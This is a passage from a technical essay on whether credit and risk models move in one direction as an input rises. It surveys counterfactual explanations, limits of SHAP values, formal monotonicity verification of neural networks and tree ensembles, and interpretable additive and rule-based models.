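Counterfactual explanations look more useful because they suggest an action. In an example from Günther and colleagues' work on explanation cards, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in an account, and advises raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also succeed, and that the advice will still hold at a higher income and an older age. From the explanation, the applicant learns only that one record, with a balance of exactly $14,000 and everything else unchanged, would get a loan.

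The hump-shaped score from the first section, 4i − 0.01i² − 3d, shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the lender approves applicants with at least 300 points. Someone with an income of 90 and no debt scores 279, so the lender refuses them and correctly advises them to earn 100, which would give them exactly 300 points. If they find a job that pays 310 instead, they score 279 again and the lender still refuses them.

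Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identified monotonicity as one of the unstated assumptions behind such advice. A model might learn that people with two to four years in their job are good borrowers and those with five or more are not. It might also learn an interaction like the one in the first section, where more debt raises the score of high earners. People seldom control a feature exactly, so they may overshoot or undershoot the target. Without monotonicity, either could leave them worse off than before.

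Even if a model were monotonic, some plans could still fail. Barocas and colleagues consider an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs, which resets their length of employment, a feature the model also uses. The model could be increasing in both features and still refuse this applicant, because one has risen and the other has fallen.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit doesn't have to say in which direction a value counted against the applicant. The official interpretation of the credit rules allows the lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Barocas and colleagues point out that if the model isn't monotonic in that feature, the applicant can't tell whether the value was too high or too low.

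How a lender finds the counterfactual also matters. Günther and colleagues distinguish the nearest input that would change the decision from one that would change it but may not be the nearest. The nearest one is always informative, because every input closer to the applicant must get the same refusal. The other kind is uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions in general, and practical search methods produce this kind because they don't guarantee the shortest distance. Even the nearest counterfactual describes only the inputs on the applicant's side of the target, so it doesn't show whether saving more than the target would also work.

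Some researchers have tried to make the advice match what people expect. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives the example of an applicant earning £35,000 whose loan would be approved at £50,000, and who would naturally expect approval at £52,000 too. Its search method therefore favours "resilient" counterfactuals, which remain valid when a person goes past the target in a way consistent with monotonicity. The method looks for targets where the expectation holds, without changing the model. A lender can also report a range of values instead of a single one. In the user study of *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations with ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with a control group, while single-point counterfactuals did not.

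### Reporting where a reading holds

Explanation cards extend this idea to everything the recipient is likely to assume. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also check, and state in plain language, which conclusions it supports. Their sample loan card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any amount above 100, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but changes in job or number of dependants might. According to the card, similar applicants would get the same advice if they are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 Deutschmarks.

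The promise about amounts above 100 is a limited form of monotonicity. It covers only the decision, so the score may go up and down as long as it stays above the cut-off, and it applies only to people who meet the stated conditions. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if it comes with a region like this, around either the target or the applicant. It isn't enough if more savings would work only for someone whose other details match the applicant's exactly, because practically no one else has those details, nor will the applicant two years later. A region may be too small to be useful, but the card shows its size.

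The provider can find such regions in a single decision tree by following the branches. This takes much more computation for a large ensemble, and the provider might have to report on the card that the region is tiny.

The SHAP card adds to the dependence plot. For one patient, it takes the 50 most similar patients, plots their SHAP values for age and fits a curve through them. It also varies the age of each of these patients, with everything else fixed, and draws two dotted lines at the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on the prediction when the lines lie close to it. For the patient whose prediction fell with age, the lines lie far apart, which shows the doctor that this reading fails.

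The dotted lines come from ICE curves, shifted to a common starting point and limited to similar patients. So the trustworthy evidence of direction comes from running the model on altered records, which fits the advice to query it directly. The SHAP values add little. The lines cover only the patients in the neighbourhood and the ages the analyst tried. Nobody has yet tested in a user study whether the cards prevent misreadings, and Günther and colleagues name this as future work.

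They also prove that a SHAP plot approximately reflects the model's behaviour in a region when each SHAP value barely varies among cases with the same value of its own feature. If this leftover variance averages at most ε for each feature, an additive model g reproduces f in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. Each curve of g is the average SHAP value at each value of the feature. By completeness, the error f − g is the sum of d leftovers, one per feature, where a leftover is the difference between a SHAP value and that average. The square of a sum of d terms is at most d times the sum of their squares, and each squared leftover averages at most ε, so the mean squared error is at most d × dε = d²ε.

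The bound is exact for the product x₁x₂ when the features are independent with variance 1. The leftover variance of each SHAP value is then ¼, so the bound is 2² × ¼ = 1, which equals the additive model's actual error. With more features, the SHAP values must stay closer to their curves to guarantee the same accuracy. If a model of risk has ten features and each SHAP value typically strays by 0.01 from its curve, the additive model's typical error could be as large as 0.1, or ten percentage points of risk, under the theorem.

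A small average error doesn't guarantee that the model's output moves in the same direction as the additive curve. If the curve rises by two percentage points over the region and the typical error is three points, the output might fall for many cases. Approximate additivity can thus justify statements about large effects in a neighbourhood, but for small effects the analyst still has to look at the individual lines.

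Another reply is to report interactions separately, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* does by splitting each SHAP value into a main effect and a share of each pairwise interaction. In the earlier example, with μ₂ = 1 and x₂ = −0.5, the main effect of x₁ is x₁ − μ₁ and the whole interaction is −1.5(x₁ − μ₁). Their sum, −0.5(x₁ − μ₁), has the correct direction, but the reader must add the whole interaction, not just the half that SHAP assigns to x₁. In a model with thirty features, the reader would have to add 29 interactions to a feature's main effect, and would still miss interactions among three or more features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) argues that interaction values give the strength and sign of an interaction but not its kind. Its taxonomy classifies the effects in a single prediction and flags cases in which an interaction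 has reversed a feature's direction, and the user does not need to know which other feature is responsible.

### Features with no direction

Analysts also use SHAP to summarise a whole model by ranking features by their average absolute SHAP value. This ranking doesn't show direction, but readers may infer one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that such an inference can be wrong. In their counterexample, the output is a(x₁² − average of x₁²) + cx₂, where x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero. If a is large, x₁ ranks first, but the best-fitting straight line through the outputs has no slope in x₁ because the function falls on one side of zero and rises on the other.

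The φ-table adds a direction column to the feature ranking. It reports the coefficients, with confidence intervals, of a linear formula fitted to the model's own outputs using the highest-ranked features. If a coefficient's interval includes zero, the table lists that feature's direction as ambiguous. For a random forest trained on California house prices, median income ranks first and has a clearly positive coefficient. Average occupancy, the number of people per household, ranks second, but its direction is ambiguous because its coefficient is −0.03 with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07. Over seven data sets, the share of top features with a clear direction ranged from 64% for bicycle rentals to 100% for a power plant and for aerofoil noise.

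Kim and colleagues also tested the table on synthetic data in which they knew each feature's role. It gave the right sign every time for features with a truly linear effect, and assigned a strong direction to features without one about 7% of the time. This is good for a summary, but the table gives the direction of a fitted line. For aerofoil noise, where every top feature had a clear direction, the linear formula accounted for only about 64% of the variation in the model's outputs. The remaining variation could include reversals in any of the features.

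If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 300, the best-fitting line through the hump-shaped score 4i − 0.01i² has a slope of +1. With enough data, the confidence interval would exclude zero and the table would list income as positive, even though the score falls as income rises for the third of applicants with incomes above 200. An ambiguous entry doesn't prove that the model is non-monotonic in that feature, because strongly correlated features can make the coefficients unstable even when the model is monotonic in each of them. The φ-table can still keep a reader from assuming that every important feature has a direction, and it can suggest which features to examine first for violating pairs.

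## Checking a trained model for monotonicity

A lender can check directly whether its model ever lowers a score as income rises, without inferring this from an explanation. The trained model is a fixed formula, and the lender knows all its parameters. In principle, a computer can therefore either prove that the model is monotonic in income over a stated domain or find two inputs, differing only in income, where the higher income gets the lower score. This is the most serious objection to the thesis that people cannot get monotonic relationships from black-box models. If it holds, a bank could keep its neural network and give the supervisor a proof that the score never falls as income rises.

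### Proving a direction in a neural network

The method is easiest to follow for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the features by weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units:

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ).

A unit is active when its sum is positive. Inactive units contribute nothing, so the slope of f in feature j is the total of aᵢwᵢⱼ over the active units, where wᵢⱼ is the weight that unit i gives to feature j. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) bases its check on this formula. If none of the products aᵢwᵢⱼ is negative, the slope is never negative, and the network is increasing in feature j. This sign test takes almost no computation, but a network that fails it may still be increasing, because other active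 units can outweigh the negative products.

Take a made-up score with three units, in which income i and debt d both run from 0 to 1:

score = 2·ReLU(i + 1) − 3·ReLU(i + d − 1) + ReLU(2i − 1).

For income, the products are 2, −3 and 2, so the sign test settles nothing. The first unit is always active. The other two can be on or off, which leaves four cases:

| Second unit | Third unit | Slope in income | Where this happens |
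|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 2 | i + d below 1, i below 0.5 |
| off | on | 4 | i + d below 1, i above 0.5 |
| on | on | 1 | i + d above 1, i above 0.5 |
| on | off | −1 | i + d above 1, i below 0.5 |

The last case makes the network non-monotonic. With a debt of 0.8, an applicant scores 2.3 at an income of 0.3 and 2.2 at an income of 0.4. But if the lender only considers applicants with debts of up to 0.4, the second unit switches on only at incomes above 0.6, where the third unit is already on, so the last case never arises. On this smaller domain the slope is at least 1 everywhere, so the network is increasing in income although it still fails the sign test. Trained networks can rely heavily on this kind of cancellation. In one that Liu and colleagues trained to be monotonic, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotonic feature to the output had a negative product.

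With a hundred units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, too many to list. Liu and colleagues therefore turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The program looks for the input x that minimises the slope,

a₁w₁ⱼz₁ + … + aₙwₙⱼzₙ,

subject to one condition for each unit,

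lᵢ(1 − zᵢ) ≤ wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values that the unit's sum can reach in the domain. For the second unit above, the sum runs from −1 to 1 over the full range of debts, so the condition is −(1 − z) ≤ i + d − 1 ≤ z. Setting z to 0 forces the sum to be zero or less, and setting it to 1 forces the sum to be zero or more, so z has to match the state of the unit. If the minimum slope is zero or more, the network is increasing over the whole domain. If it is negative, the input where it occurs shows the analyst where to look for a violating pair.

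Solvers for such programs use branch and bound. They compute a quick lower limit on the slope and split the problem only where that limit is inconclusive. In the example with debts of up to 0.4, the second and third units could each be on or off, so the quick limit is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The solver then splits on the second unit. If it is off, the slope is at least 2. If it is on, income is at least 0.6, which switches the third unit on and makes the slope exactly 1. These two sub-problems prove that the slope is never negative, without listing all the cases. The solver doesn't need the exact minimum either, since any lower limit of zero or more is enough for a proof.

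*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls branch and bound the state of the art, because methods that encode the whole network exactly cannot handle large networks. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers split either the input range or the state of a single unit, and compute bounds for many sub-problems at once on GPUs.

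### What worst-case hardness means in practice

No checker is likely to be fast on every network. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU network obeys a monotonicity rule is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is in essence a pair of inputs that violates the rule, which can be checked by running the model twice. A co-NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, such as showing that no assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. A method that was fast on all networks would therefore give fast methods for all of those problems, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

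A second paper, Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives an explicit construction for the one-feature case. It starts from the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Wurm builds a network g with one input per variable. Its first units convert each input into two degrees of truth between 0 and 1, one for the variable and one for its opposite. Both are zero when the input is exactly one half. Further units add up the three degrees in each clause and cap the total at 1. The network then adds up the clauses, subtracts the number of clauses minus one, and applies a ReLU. The output g(z) is 1 at any assignment that satisfies every clause. If no assignment does, g is zero everywhere, because an input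 between 0 and 1 never gives a higher output than the true-or-false assignment it rounds to.

The last step adds an input t, which runs from 0 to 1, and makes the output ReLU(g(z) − t). If the formula has no solution, g is always zero, so the output is zero for every t, which counts as non-decreasing. If the formula has a solution z, the output there is 1 at t = 0 and 0 at t = 1, which is a violating pair. The network is therefore non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so any method that can check this also solves the logic problem. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network needs only about 1,200 units.

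The theorem shows that some networks of this size are too hard for any known checker, but a network trained on loan records may not be one of them, because nobody designed its weights to encode a logic puzzle. Having few features also limits the difficulty. With a single hidden layer of 100 units and four features, at most about 4.1 million of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active units can occur, because each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, and 100 such boundaries divide four-dimensional space into at most that many regions. With thirty features the limit exceeds 10²⁵, so the solver has to rule out most combinations without examining them individually. The only way to find out how long a particular model takes to check is to run the solver, and if it runs out of time, whether the model is monotonic remains unknown.

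Published verification times vary widely. Liu and colleagues verified networks with 100 hidden units in under four seconds on a 48-core machine, but consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, they check each pair of layers separately. A network is increasing if every pair is, but it can also be increasing when one pair is not, so they train the network to make every pair pass. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, needed 48 minutes to find the pair of inputs that most violated monotonicity in a single feature, in a small network that predicts cars' fuel economy. Searching only among altered versions of one fixed car took seconds.

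Smooth activation functions make the problem even harder. Wurm's 2026 paper proves this for sigmoid units, which helps explain why exact checkers handle only piecewise-linear networks.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) handles larger networks by computing guaranteed bounds on the slope instead of its exact minimum. The paper tests a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, using 100 people and varying one feature over its full range while holding the others fixed. The method proved that the prediction rises throughout with weekly working hours for 98 of them, with education for 58, with age for 40 and with capital gains for 5. These figures do not establish the paper's conclusion that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains, because the method can fail to prove a direction either when the slope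 changes sign or when the bounds are too loose.

### Tree ensembles

The output of a decision-tree ensemble changes in steps, so a checker has to compare predictions for pairs of inputs instead of measuring slopes. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) does this for models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The predicted risk should never fall as the shaking gets stronger. Kumar rewrote each tree as nested if-then-else expressions, added them up, and gave the resulting formula to a solver. The solver either finds two sites that differ only in shaking, where the site with stronger shaking has the lower predicted risk, or proves that no such pair exists.

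For an unconstrained model of 100 trees, the solver found a pair within one second. Raising the peak ground acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the log-odds of sliding by 0.15, or about four percentage points for a site with even odds. For a model trained under a monotonicity constraint, the solver took 480 seconds to prove that no pair exists. Kumar then proved the same thing in 0.6 seconds by checking the constrained model one tree at a time, which is enough for the same reason as with the thousand trees in the first section. This shortcut has the same weakness as the sign test for networks, since a single tree whose output falls makes it inconclusive even if the other trees make up for the fall.

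Exact verification is NP-complete for tree ensembles too, as Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) explain in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. Their tool therefore reports upper and lower limits that tighten for as long as it runs. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) instead divides the domain in two whenever the solver runs out of time. This method confirmed that models of at most 50 trees, trained under a monotonicity constraint on a simple synthetic data set, were monotonic. Kumar cites later work on a related property, sensitivity to a feature, that handles 800 trees.

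### Testing without access to the formula

A bank that buys a scoring model from a vendor may be able to run it but not inspect it. The bank can look for violating pairs by drawing a random applicant, raising one feature and comparing the two outputs. If 0.1% of such pairs violate monotonicity, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000 tests. If only one pair in a million violates monotonicity, it takes about three million tests, which is still feasible for a fast model.

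Plots of individual curves can miss a violation in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, using a penalty that discouraged negative slopes in four counts of past convictions. For one defendant, the predicted risk rose with each count when the other three stayed fixed. Yet the search found an altered record in which each count was the same or lower but the predicted risk was higher. When the counts are lowered one at a time from the real record to the altered one, the risk must rise at some step, and that step is a violating pair in a single feature. None of the four curves includes that step.

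*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) guides the search with a single decision tree, trained mostly on random inputs to imitate the unknown model. A solver finds pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity in the tree, which is easy because the tree is small and its formula is known. The method then tests each pair on the real model. If the real model also orders a pair the wrong way, the search ends. Otherwise, the method adds the real model's outputs for these inputs to the tree's training data, retrains the tree and tries again.

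They tested 90 models, made by training nine learning algorithms on ten public data sets, using groups of two to ten features that they expected to have a positive or negative effect. The method found violations in 68 models, compared with 58 for a random search that spreads its test pairs widely and 42 for a standard property-testing tool. It also needed fewer tests and less time, but it missed violations in nine models where one of the other two found them. All nine were trained on two data sets where the models were inaccurate and the tree imitated them poorly. If the tree is monotonic, the method stops without finding a violation, though the model may still have some.

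LightGBM, one of the nine algorithms, was supposed to enforce the directions during training. Sharma and Wehrheim's method still found violating pairs in two of the ten LightGBM models, while the other two testing methods found none. A validator therefore has reason to check constrained models too.

### Which violations matter

A proof of monotonicity covers only the domain the analyst specifies. Kumar used a box that runs from roughly the lowest to the highest observed value of each feature and contains all but two of the 7,291 sites. Unlike individual curves, the check needs no data, so the lender in the earlier example can set the income limit at $200,000 and find the reversal, even though all its customers earn less than $100,000.

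A box also includes combinations that nobody could have. The analyst can rule out many of them by adding conditions, since Wurm's definition allows the domain to be any set of linear inequalities. In the FICO challenge data, for example, the analyst could require that a borrower opened the latest account no earlier than the oldest. This would show whether the neural network's reversal on recent accounts still occurs among possible borrowers. Combinations that are possible but very unlikely are harder to exclude. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that an arbitrary pair from a solver may not resemble any real case, so when they collect violations for retraining, they search only among altered versions of real records.

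A strict check also fails a model for any violation, however small. Liu and colleagues report that when they trained networks with a penalty on negative slopes, the minimum slope always ended up slightly below zero, until they penalized any slope below a small positive value. Without that change, their networks would have failed the check by a barely noticeable margin. A validator can instead seek a proof that the output never falls by more than a chosen amount ε, which changes the condition to f(x) ≤ f(x′) + ε. The same solvers can handle this because it only adds a constant. Choosing ε takes judgement, since even a tiny fall can turn an approval into a refusal for someone just at the cut-off.

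One can measure how far a model is from monotonic by the largest fall in its prediction, the share of real cases that have a violating partner, or the share of the domain where violations occur. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, half of all applicants might have a violating partner even though the prediction never falls by more than a tiny amount, or the prediction might fall steeply only in a part of the domain that contains no applicants. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) develops a method that counts the regions of the domain where a tree ensemble is sensitive to a feature, and notes that counting them is harder than determining whether any exist.

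### How often unconstrained models fail

Checking an unconstrained model usually turns up a violation. In Sharma and Wehrheim's experiment, 75 of 80 models violated an expected direction, leaving out LightGBM and counting the nine models that only the other two methods caught. This figure overstates the problem. A model counted as a failure if a single feature in the group violated its expected direction, so most of its features may have followed theirs. The expected directions were also the testers' own assumptions, partly drawn from earlier studies. Logistic regression failed on eight of the ten data sets, although with two classes it always has a global direction in every feature. Where it failed on two-class data, that direction was the opposite of the expected one.

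Sivaraman and colleagues trained small neural networks on public data sets, chose the best-fitting ones, and searched altered versions of each test case for violations of monotonicity. In a model of fuel economy, they found violations for 6% of test cases when the car's weight changed and 53% when engine size changed. In a model of Boston house prices, the figures were 8% for the number of rooms and 17% for the crime rate. In a network that predicts heart disease with 85% accuracy, they were 75% for blood pressure, 88% for cholesterol, and 99% when both could change together. These figures include violations of any size.

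Kumar's results are the starkest, with unconstrained tree ensembles violating the rule about shaking in all 120 soil profiles and unconstrained additive models, whose curves anyone can inspect, violating it in 116. One reason may be that the data contain few sites in some regions, where nothing keeps the model from going the wrong way. A toy example from Sharma and Wehrheim shows that a model can break a rule even when its training data follow it. In their five loan records, longer employment contracts never go with smaller loans. But a decision tree that reproduces all five records gives a high loan to an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9, and only a medium loan if the contract length is 10. None of the five people combines a contract shorter than 10 with an income of 30 or more, so the tree had no data on such applicants.

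Someone with access to a model of moderate size can often find out whether its prediction moves in only one direction as an input increases, so opacity alone does not keep a bank or a supervisor from knowing. But in most of the unconstrained models that researchers have checked, at least one expected direction did not hold, so no explanation could have supplied it. The evidence for credit models is thinner. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* shows an unconstrained model of Taiwanese credit-card borrowers whose predicted risk dips in places as repayment status worsens, and the network trained on the FICO data reversed at least one expected direction. All of these models were trained on public data sets, and a bank's own model, with more data and more careful preparation, could do better or worse.

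## Linear and additive models, whose directions can be read

A bank doesn't need to search its model for violating pairs if it chooses one in which anyone can see the direction of each input's effect. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for using such models wherever a wrong decision can seriously harm someone.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be fully faithful to it, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%. It can also match the model's outputs but compute them differently. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on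 race. Rudin replies that their linear model may have depended on race only because race correlates with age and criminal history. A linear model fitted to a black box's outputs could therefore show a direction for a feature that the black box ignores.

The failures of average curves and SHAP values support this premise, but the verification results do not. A proof that a network's score never falls as income rises is exactly true of the network, although it describes far too little of the network's behaviour to replace it. Rudin's reasoning applies to explanations that try to reproduce all of a model's behaviour, and a direction is only one property of that behaviour.

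Another premise is that an interpretable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model's own calculation. The form of the model determines whether a person can read a direction from that calculation.

Finally, Rudin argues that interpretable models lose little accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features. With finite data, many models that predict differently usually come close to the best accuracy. Rudin expects this collection, called a Rashomon set, to include a simple model when it is large. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that researchers still dispute this premise. The credit model described below supports the premise on one data set.

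The argument for interpretable models does not require them to be monotonic. Rudin holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and lists monotonicity as one of several constraints that can provide it. On Rudin's spectrum, a model that is only forced to increase in one variable is lightly constrained and far from fully transparent.

### Linear models and the logistic link

A linear model computes the score

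s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d.

If x₁ goes up by one unit and nothing else changes, the score changes by β₁, whatever the other values are. The sign and size of β₁ therefore give the direction and size of the effect for everyone.

Logistic regression turns this score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of p in x₁ is β₁ × p(1 − p), which always has the same sign as β₁. Its size varies, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

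*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a coefficient of 1.61 multiplies a person's odds by five for each extra unit of the feature. Alice has a risk of 0.10 and Bob has one of 0.25. One more unit raises Alice's risk to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, which puts Bob above the 0.5 threshold for high risk. For someone who starts at 0.90, the same unit adds only about 0.08. All three can tell from the coefficient that their risk would rise, but to find out by how much, they have to convert to odds and back.

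The same thing happens in scoring systems simple enough to fill in by hand. Rudin shows one for reoffending, in which five items add up to a score between −1 and 4. The predicted risks at these scores are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, so each extra point raises the risk by 7 to 23 percentage points. Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. The coefficient of 1.61 then adds 0.31 to anyone's risk until the risk reaches 1. Every direction stays the same because the line never falls.

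Lenders often also split a feature into ranges, which changes how to read its direction. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, but the inputs include yes-or-no indicators for ranges of a feature such as the debt ratio. One feature then has several coefficients, and no single one gives its direction. The reader has to put the ranges in order and check that the coefficients only go up or only go down. Together, the coefficients form a step-shaped curve, so the model is additive in the original features.

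### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

When x₁ rises from a to b and everything else stays fixed, all the other terms cancel and the score changes by f₁(b) − f₁(a). If the curve f₁ never falls, the score never falls for anyone. If f₁ is lower at b than at a, raising x₁ from a to b lowers everyone's score and gives a violating pair. The model is therefore increasing in a feature exactly when that feature's curve is, so a reader can check the curve instead of running a solver. The reversal beyond $100,000 of income that individual curves missed in the lender's example could not occur in an additive model, because it needs an interaction.

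Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a popular current form of additive model, in *InterpretML*, a paper on the software package of that name. Training starts from a constant. The program fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. It then does the same with the next feature, cycling through all the features up to thousands of times. Since each tree uses one feature, all the trees for a given feature, such as income, add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the program stores as a table. An EBM can thus contain as many trees as an opaque ensemble, but the reader needs only one curve per feature.

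This also makes monotonicity trivial to check. InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* gives a default of at most 1,024 intervals per feature, so a computer needs at most 1,023 comparisons between neighbouring intervals to establish a feature's direction. For some neural networks, no known solver can answer the same question.

Researchers have used EBMs for credit scoring and for controlling wind farms. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which EBMs performed about as well as gradient boosting. By default, InterpretML's EBMs are not purely additive, because they include 0.9 terms per feature that each combine two features. A model with 20 features gets 18 such terms, so the average feature appears in about two of them.

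### Cases where the direction is harder to read

The simplest difficulty is a linear model with a product term:

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂.

The slope in x₁ is β₁ + β₃x₂, so the sign of β₁ gives the direction only where x₂ is zero. Measuring x₂ from a different zero point can change that sign without changing the model. In the first section's score with an interaction, 2i − 5d + 0.05id, the coefficient of debt is −5. If the lender measures income from $150,000 instead of from zero, the coefficient becomes −5 + 0.05 × 150 = +2.5, but every applicant still gets the same score.

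The slope is a straight line in x₂, so the reader only has to compute it at the lowest and highest values of x₂. If both results have the same sign, the direction is global. If incomes run from 0 to 200, debt has no global direction, because its slope is −5 at one end and +5 at the other. Income has a global direction because its slope has the same sign at the lowest and highest debt.

Terms that combine two curves are harder to read. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the example

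f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The curve for x₁ alone is −0.1x₁, which falls everywhere. But the output rises with x₁ at a slope of 0.9 as long as x₁ is smaller than x₂, and falls only when x₁ is larger.

The curve isn't unique either, because adding a function of x₁ to the curve and subtracting it from the combined term leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A common remedy is to require the combined term to average zero over each of its features. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this turns the curve for x₁ into 0.9x₁ − x₁²/2 plus a constant, which rises until x₁ reaches 0.9. The same model can therefore have a curve that falls everywhere or one that mostly rises, and neither shows that the direction of x₁'s effect depends on whether x₁ is smaller than x₂. The second curve is the partial dependence curve of x₁, apart from a constant, so it hides opposite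 effects in the same way.

The curve for x₁ alone no longer shows the direction, but a computer can still find it quickly. When x₁ goes up one step, the score changes only through that curve and the terms that pair x₁ with another feature. Each of these terms has a different partner feature, so the analyst can find the smallest change in each term separately. Adding these to the change in the curve gives the smallest possible change in the score. If this sum is zero or more at every step, the score never decreases as x₁ increases, whatever the values of the other features. With InterpretML's default settings, this check takes at most a few hundred thousand subtractions for a feature with five partners. InterpretML recommends leaving out every paired term that contains a feature if the model has to be monotonic in that feature, which is stricter than necessary.

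A model of a few rules can be easy to follow without having a direction. Rudin gives a list that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can memorise this model and apply it in seconds. Yet for a woman with two prior offences, it predicts no arrest at 19, an arrest at 22 and no arrest at 30, so it is not monotonic in age. It is monotonic in prior offences, because at any age and for either sex, more offences never change the prediction from an arrest to no arrest. The reader can verify both facts by going through the rules, with no solver and no data.

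Lipton raises the opposite problem, a model that has clear directions but is too big to understand. Lipton argues that, in the strictest sense, a person understands a model only if they can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, no type of model is interpretable in itself. A linear model with hundreds of features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is a serious objection to Rudin's premise that interpretable models provide their own explanations, but it matters less for directions, because even in a linear model with 500 features, a reader can find the direction of any one feature by looking up its coefficient.

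The answer may still be of little use if the lender computes many of the 500 features from the same few facts. Suppose a score includes both income and the ratio of debt to income. If an applicant with debts gets a raise and their debt stays the same, the ratio falls, so they have to combine two coefficients to find the raise's effect. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which makes this problem more common. He also warns that a coefficient's sign can depend on which other features are in the model, so it may be a poor guide to the real outcome.

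Correlated features cause a similar instability in additive models. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which an outcome depended on three features, one of which was nearly a function of a fourth. An additive model trained on the right three features had an error of 0.528, and one that used the fourth feature instead had an error of 0.539. Noise in the outcome alone accounts for an error of 0.5. The two models predict almost equally well but show curves for different features. Rudin regards having several good models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, while Zhang and colleagues consider it a reason to show experts several models. Once a lender has chosen a model, the curves still show exactly how that model treats applicants.

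### The FICO challenge model

In its 2018 challenge, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts whether a homeowner will fall at least 90 days behind on payments, and then to explain it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes one team's entry, a model that needed no separate explanation. Rudin was on the team.

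Their model first turns each feature into steps. One feature, the external risk estimate, is a summary score for which higher values mean a safer borrower. The model adds points to a borrower's risk if the estimate is below 64, more if it is below 71, and so on, and a fixed −1.094 for everyone who has an estimate. A borrower collects the points for every condition they meet:

| External risk estimate | Sum of the steps | Points |
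|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 | 1.799 |
| 64–70 | 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 | 1.017 |
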